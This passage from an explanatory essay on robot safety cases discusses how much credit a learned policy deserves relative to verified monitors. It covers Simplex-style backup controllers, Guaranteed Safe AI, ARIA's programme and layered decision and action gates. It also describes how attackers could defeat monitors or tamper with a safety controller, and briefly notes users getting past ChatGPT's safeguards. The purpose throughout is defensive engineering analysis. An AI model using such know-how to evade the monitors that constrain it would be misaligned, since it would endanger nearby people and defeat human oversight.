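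Littlewood and Rushby include the harm from false stops in their estimate of total risk. They calculate the risk from missed demands by multiplying the frequency of demands by the bound on joint failure and by the harm each missed demand causes. They then add each layer's rate of false stops multiplied by the harm a false stop causes. A false stop mostly wastes time for the parcel arm, but it can cause an injury with a humanoid. Where false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of a monitor having a flaw that causes them may have to be about 1 in a million, whereas 1 in 1,000 is already useful for flaws that cause missed failures.

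A false alarm made an emergency worse on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. While the pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that its program met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

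Suppressing false alarms can be just as dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Both had faults, but neither counted as failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The rule made the backup warning depend on the system it was supposed to check. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false ones.

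### When an attacker chooses the situation

If an attacker marks every box with a pattern that makes the policy overlook hands, P(A fails) rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1. The bound becomes

C + P(B is imperfect) = 1/100,000 + 1/100,

or about 1 in 100. The learned policy no longer contributes anything, and making it ten times more reliable on ordinary approaches would not change the result. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect would reduce the bound to about 1 in 1,000.

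This figure is mainly the chance that B has a fault. A patient attacker may find such a fault and use it on every approach, but if B has none, no choice of boxes, lighting or movements within its operating assumptions will defeat it. Two layers with only average-case evidence would both be vulnerable, even if their failures on ordinary days were independent, because the attacker could look for a situation that defeats both.

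C may not stay at 1 in 100,000 under attack either. The estimate holds if C represents doubt about a permanent flaw, since an attacker can't create a design error that doesn't exist. But if part of C is the chance of glare in a shared camera, an attacker with a bright lamp can cause it at any time. Sharing a sensor is therefore riskier under attack than an ordinary year's records would suggest.

An attacker may also target the protective layer itself. In 2017, attackers planted malicious software in the safety system of an industrial plant. A proof about B's program no longer applies if someone replaces that program. Keeping B's controller off the network and requiring a physical key to change its software make such an attack harder, though someone inside the depot could still tamper with the controller.

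## Should a learned policy count towards the safety case?

The two-layer calculation counted the learned policy as one layer of protection. Because the policy failed to slow the arm on only 1 approach in 1,000, the calculation could allow a 1% chance of a fault in the scanner's program. Engineers disagree about whether a safety case should rely on a learned policy in this way.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, such as "the parcel arm causes at most one hazardous event a year", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on something people can inspect, like a test record, a proof or a measurement of the brakes. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that no credible new information should be able to overturn a sound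 case. Assessors should therefore look for reasons why the case might be wrong, record any gap as a remaining doubt, and show that the risk from it is negligible.

A component's credit is how much the safety case relies on it. A component without credit may still be useful, but the system has to be acceptably safe even if that component always does the wrong thing.

### The argument for giving no credit

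Bloomfield and Rushby argue from what they call the dependability perspective, which tries to place as little trust as possible in learned components. The argument for giving a learned policy no credit in the safety case has the following premises.

1. The failure rate that the case must establish is too low for testing to show.
2. Nobody understands the inside of the network well enough to make up the difference.
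3. Engineers can specify a simple monitor exactly and verify it.
4. The monitor can always bring the robot to a safe state.

If all four are true, the safety case can rely on the monitor, and relying on the policy as well would only add doubt. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of unknown origin similarly.

The opposite approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek evidence about the learned component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. They see a continuum between the two approaches and merit in both, but cover only the end they favour. They also accept that many uses of AI need far less assurance than an aircraft does, but find it hard to say which parts of a full safety case those uses could leave out.

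### Tasks that tolerate more failures

The claim that the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate by testing comes from aircraft and reactors, but many robot tasks allow a higher rate. A laundry robot could ruin one shirt in 1,000 and still be worth having, and a few thousand trials can support a claim of that rate. Bloomfield and Rushby think a case built on statistically valid tests could be adequate where a failure poses no immediate threat to life, though they say the usual benchmarks for AI systems don't qualify.

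But the tolerable rate depends on the harm, and one robot can cause several kinds. It may be acceptable for the laundry robot to ruin a shirt now and then, but not for it to hit a child that often. When a collision is tolerable, it is usually because another layer of protection limits the harm. A bump from the parcel arm is acceptable only if a force limit or the arm's low weight already prevents it from crushing a hand. The objection is therefore right about many failures, but it often depends on conventional protection already being in place.

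Engineers can also reduce testing by building up evidence in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, a failure-free test of n hours makes another 10n hours without failure likely. A fleet that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year would then need only about 10,000 hours of testing beforehand, and the first year's record would serve as evidence for the second year. Phil Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, objects that this exposes early users to more risk, but he accepts the method where the initial confidence is justified. That confidence isn't justified for a large learned policy, because it is supposed to come from understanding the design, and engineers don't have that understanding.

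### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof might replace that understanding, since a computer can check a proof about a network that no person understands. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees that have three ingredients:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
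- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate.

For the parcel arm, the world model would describe how the arm, the boxes and the worker can move. The specification might allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful contact per year. The verifier could supply a proof that covers every input, an upper bound on the probability, or an estimate of that bound that becomes exact as computing time increases. The guarantee would apply to the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so it wouldn't necessarily require a proof about the policy alone.

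Dalrymple and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that tests are not enough. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. The comparison shows how much a theory can achieve. However, bridge engineers could measure how iron behaves under load, and nobody yet has a theory of that quality for large neural networks.

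Critics doubt the world model most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees. A defender replied in a comment on Dickson's piece that designers should build systems whose safety can be proved.

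A sound world model has to allow for everything that could happen. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, asked how anyone could do that for human psychology. A model used to prevent collisions doesn't have to represent psychology, because it can treat the worker as an object that may move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres a second. That covers every intention he might have, but not a child running faster than the limit. It is much harder to see an equivalent for a person who misunderstands what the robot is about to do.

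Dalrymple took the idea to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he launched a £59 million programme. The programme has since moved away from robots. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had cancelled the plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

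The programme's revised plan of May 2026 is cautious about learned controllers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She prefers learned certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check. Robots that work among people appear only in a list of possible applications. For physical systems in general, the plan mentions a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and a guarantee that covers all three together. This closely resembles the Simplex architecture, so for robots the proposal may lead to much the same design as the dependability perspective.

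None of this refutes Guaranteed Safe AI, since the programme runs until the end of 2027 and its directors attribute the change to the pace of AI progress. But the work so far gives no grounds for crediting a large robot policy in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby call the idea speculative, which seems fair while verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than a VLA.

### What a monitor has to recognise

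A monitor can be simple only if simple sensors can measure what it has to check. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment shows where the drone is, and ordinary software can turn it back, so no part of the protection needs machine learning. Similarly, a laser scanner can stop the parcel arm whenever anything comes too close.

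A self-driving car is harder to monitor because it can encounter almost anything on the road. A radar that triggers emergency braking needs no learning, but it covers only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A monitor that could tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag would intervene earlier and more gently, but it would need a learned network, so the safety case would again depend on a learned component.

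Semantic hazards, which depend on what things are and what they are for, are harder still. A robot can't work out from geometry alone that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. A thermal sensor can measure the stove's heat, but recognising that the object in the gripper will burn takes something like the knowledge in a vision-language model. Engineers could ban the robot from placing anything on the stove, and that rule would be easy to verify, but the robot then couldn't cook. The parcel arm has the same difficulty with a leaking drum of solvent, because it fits on the belt as well as an intact one.

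*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes a learned safety layer between the main system and a conventional emergency system. Suppose a car's main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an obstruction by radar at the last moment and brake hard. The separate learned layer, which uses a simpler model of the scene, could treat the object as a possible danger earlier and change lanes. The safety case credits this layer only with making driving smoother by reducing how often the emergency system has to act, and still relies on the emergency system for safety.

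They also suggest a perception system that predicts the next sensor readings and treats a large prediction error as a surprise. If the worker's hand vanished from the parcel arm's camera image, the system could infer that the hand was behind a carton and keep the arm away. They expect this to justify modest confidence at best.

Narrowing the conditions each monitor covers also helps. Engineers could verify several simple monitors instead of one for all driving. One might cover forward collisions on motorways below 80 miles an hour and another city traffic, with a selector switching between them. At the parcel station, one monitor could apply while the belt is running and another while the worker clears a jam. The selector must also be verified, because if it picks the wrong monitor, the right one won't be active. Bloomfield and Rushby think the choice between such conditions may be simple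 enough to verify.

The usual remedy for semantic hazards is to check the plan before the robot moves. If the robot writes out "pick up the toy, put it on the stove", a separate program can compare that sentence with a list of rules. But the program that interprets the sentence will probably be another language model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, say such checkers should be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check, but greater reliability is hard to demonstrate for rare hazards. A VLA that turns images straight into movements may have no written plan to check.

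The premise about simple monitors therefore holds for a person near a fixed arm, where measuring distance is enough, but not for the toy on the stove. Engineers who claim protection against that hazard have to give some credit to a learned component, whether they call it the policy or the monitor.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

The argument for giving the policy no credit also depends on a safe state always being available. But a humanoid can fall when it loses power, and emergency braking in a car can cause a collision from behind. Even a robot that stays upright when it stops may be holding something dangerous. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks into its path. A rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing next to the child, still holding the pan.

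A defender of the argument can use a weaker version of this premise. The proof behind the Simplex architecture requires only that the backup controller can always keep the robot out of danger, which it may be able to do without making the robot stand still. For the pan, Kim and colleagues suggest that the robot slow down, stay 1 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid collisions alone, and put the pan down somewhere farther away. But a child running at four metres a second covers that metre in a quarter of a second. The backup would also have to recognise the child and find a clear surface, so it would need the kind of perception that engineers find hard to verify.

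Whether a safe state exists is partly a design decision, because designers can sometimes change the job. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track instead of sharing a road. Similarly, designers could have a household robot carry pans only in a closed, insulated box. But buyers who want a humanoid because it can do anything a person does may not accept such restrictions.

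### Putting safety into the model

Supporters of the rival view think safety belongs chiefly in the model itself. Kim and colleagues, who reject this approach as a complete answer, describe its aim as a policy that behaves safely by construction, without depending on outside constraints. Supporters train models on human feedback and written principles, and some want safety to be a main objective from the earliest stage of training, so that it becomes part of the model's internal representation of the world. Google DeepMind's robot constitutions are an example of this approach.

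There are good reasons to count a learned policy towards the safety case. The policy processes the toy, the stove and the instruction together, while a filter on the motors detects only a hand moving at a permitted speed. A policy that recognises the danger can avoid it from the start, whereas a late correction may push the arm into positions the policy never learned to handle. SafeVLA's results in simulation also show that safety training works, at least on average.

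Kim and colleagues reply that training creates no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. If the model doesn't recognise a hazard, nothing else stops the action. Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque models intractable, and want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". "Intractable" seems too strong, since researchers have made measurable progress on alignment, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call internal tuning "welcome and necessary". But a safety case needs evidence of a low failure rate in rare situations, and better average behaviour doesn't provide it.

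The two camps may differ less in practice than their stated positions suggest. Google DeepMind combines its models' judgement with conventional collision avoidance, and Bloomfield and Rushby would be glad to use a well-trained policy. They disagree mainly about how much a safety case should be allowed to assume about that policy.

### Separate monitors for actions, decisions and people

Kim and colleagues take a middle position. They want monitors outside the model, but they think a filter on physical motion covers only one of three kinds of safety. The three are physical safety (which they call action safety), the safety of decisions, and human-centred safety, which concerns whether people find the robot predictable and understandable enough to work with. An arm that always stops five centimetres from a worker's face could satisfy every physical limit and still lack human-centred safety.

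In their design, a monitoring layer estimates all three kinds of risk. A decision gate then blocks unsuitable plans and makes the robot plan again or ask a person what they meant. An action gate, which the robot cannot bypass, checks every motor command, including those from approved plans. At the parcel station, the decision gate would reject the leaking drum and the action gate would keep the arm away from the worker's hand. The parts do separate jobs, so engineers can test or replace one without retraining the others.

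Designers also have to divide caution among the parts. If the decision gate rejects anything doubtful and the action gate adds its own wide margin, the robot may hardly move. Kim and colleagues would have the decision gate reject a risky plan only if the action gate can't maintain the necessary distance.

Their paper argues from hypothetical examples and reports no failure rates. It shows convincingly that each mechanism alone misses some hazards, but not that the combination catches enough of them. They acknowledge that a monitor built on another large model may repeat the policy's mistakes, since both may have learned from the same data. Such models can also be slow, in which case the action gate would have to move the robot cautiously until the decision gate finished.

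### What partial credit would mean

Engineers can give a learned policy partial credit through the probability of failure on demand (pfd) they enter for it in the two-layer calculation. The table shows how certain they would have to be about the scanner's program to keep the parcel arm to at most one hazardous event a year, with half of that allowance reserved for common causes.

| Pfd assumed for the policy | Clean approaches needed to support it (95%) | Highest acceptable chance of a fault in the scanner's program |
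|---|---|---|
| 1 (no credit) | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the safety case gives the policy no credit, the scanner's program would have to be ten times better than the best value Littlewood and Rushby considered credible. Even a credit of 1 in 10 brings the requirement within the range they considered credible.

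A small credit is also quick to renew after each monthly update. The station sees 25 approaches an hour, so the depot could gather enough evidence for a pfd of 1 in 10 in little more than an hour, with the scanner switched on throughout. Evidence for a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would take 15 working days, which is most of the time until the next update. The tests would have to include the night shift and the reflective jackets, and a sensor other than the policy's own camera would have to record the failures. The policy should get no credit for protecting against deliberate attacks.

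Wear in the scanner matters more if the policy doesn't count towards the safety case. With only a yearly check, the scanner's outages alone would then allow about 50 hazardous events a year. Checking it at the start of every eight-hour shift would reduce that to about one event in five years. This check takes much less effort than a long test of the policy, so it makes sense to add it before requiring more of the policy.

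The credit can also differ between claims. The depot might give the policy no credit for preventing crushing injuries and add a force limit instead. It can rely completely on the policy's record for how many times a day the scanner has to stop the arm, because a mistake there only wastes time. It has to rely on learned components to some extent for the leaking drum, with tests on real parcels and a separate check on the plan. In Europe, relying on the policy to slow the arm near people may also trigger the third-party assessment that machine-learned safety functions need.

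Finally, the depot needs a way to tell when the credit is out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which track minor claims whose failure gives early warning that a major claim may fail. For a self-driving car, the minor claim might be that it always keeps a metre away from pedestrians. The parcel station could count how often the scanner slows the arm because the policy did not. If that count doubled after an update, the depot could withdraw the policy's credit and run the arm more slowly until it found the cause.
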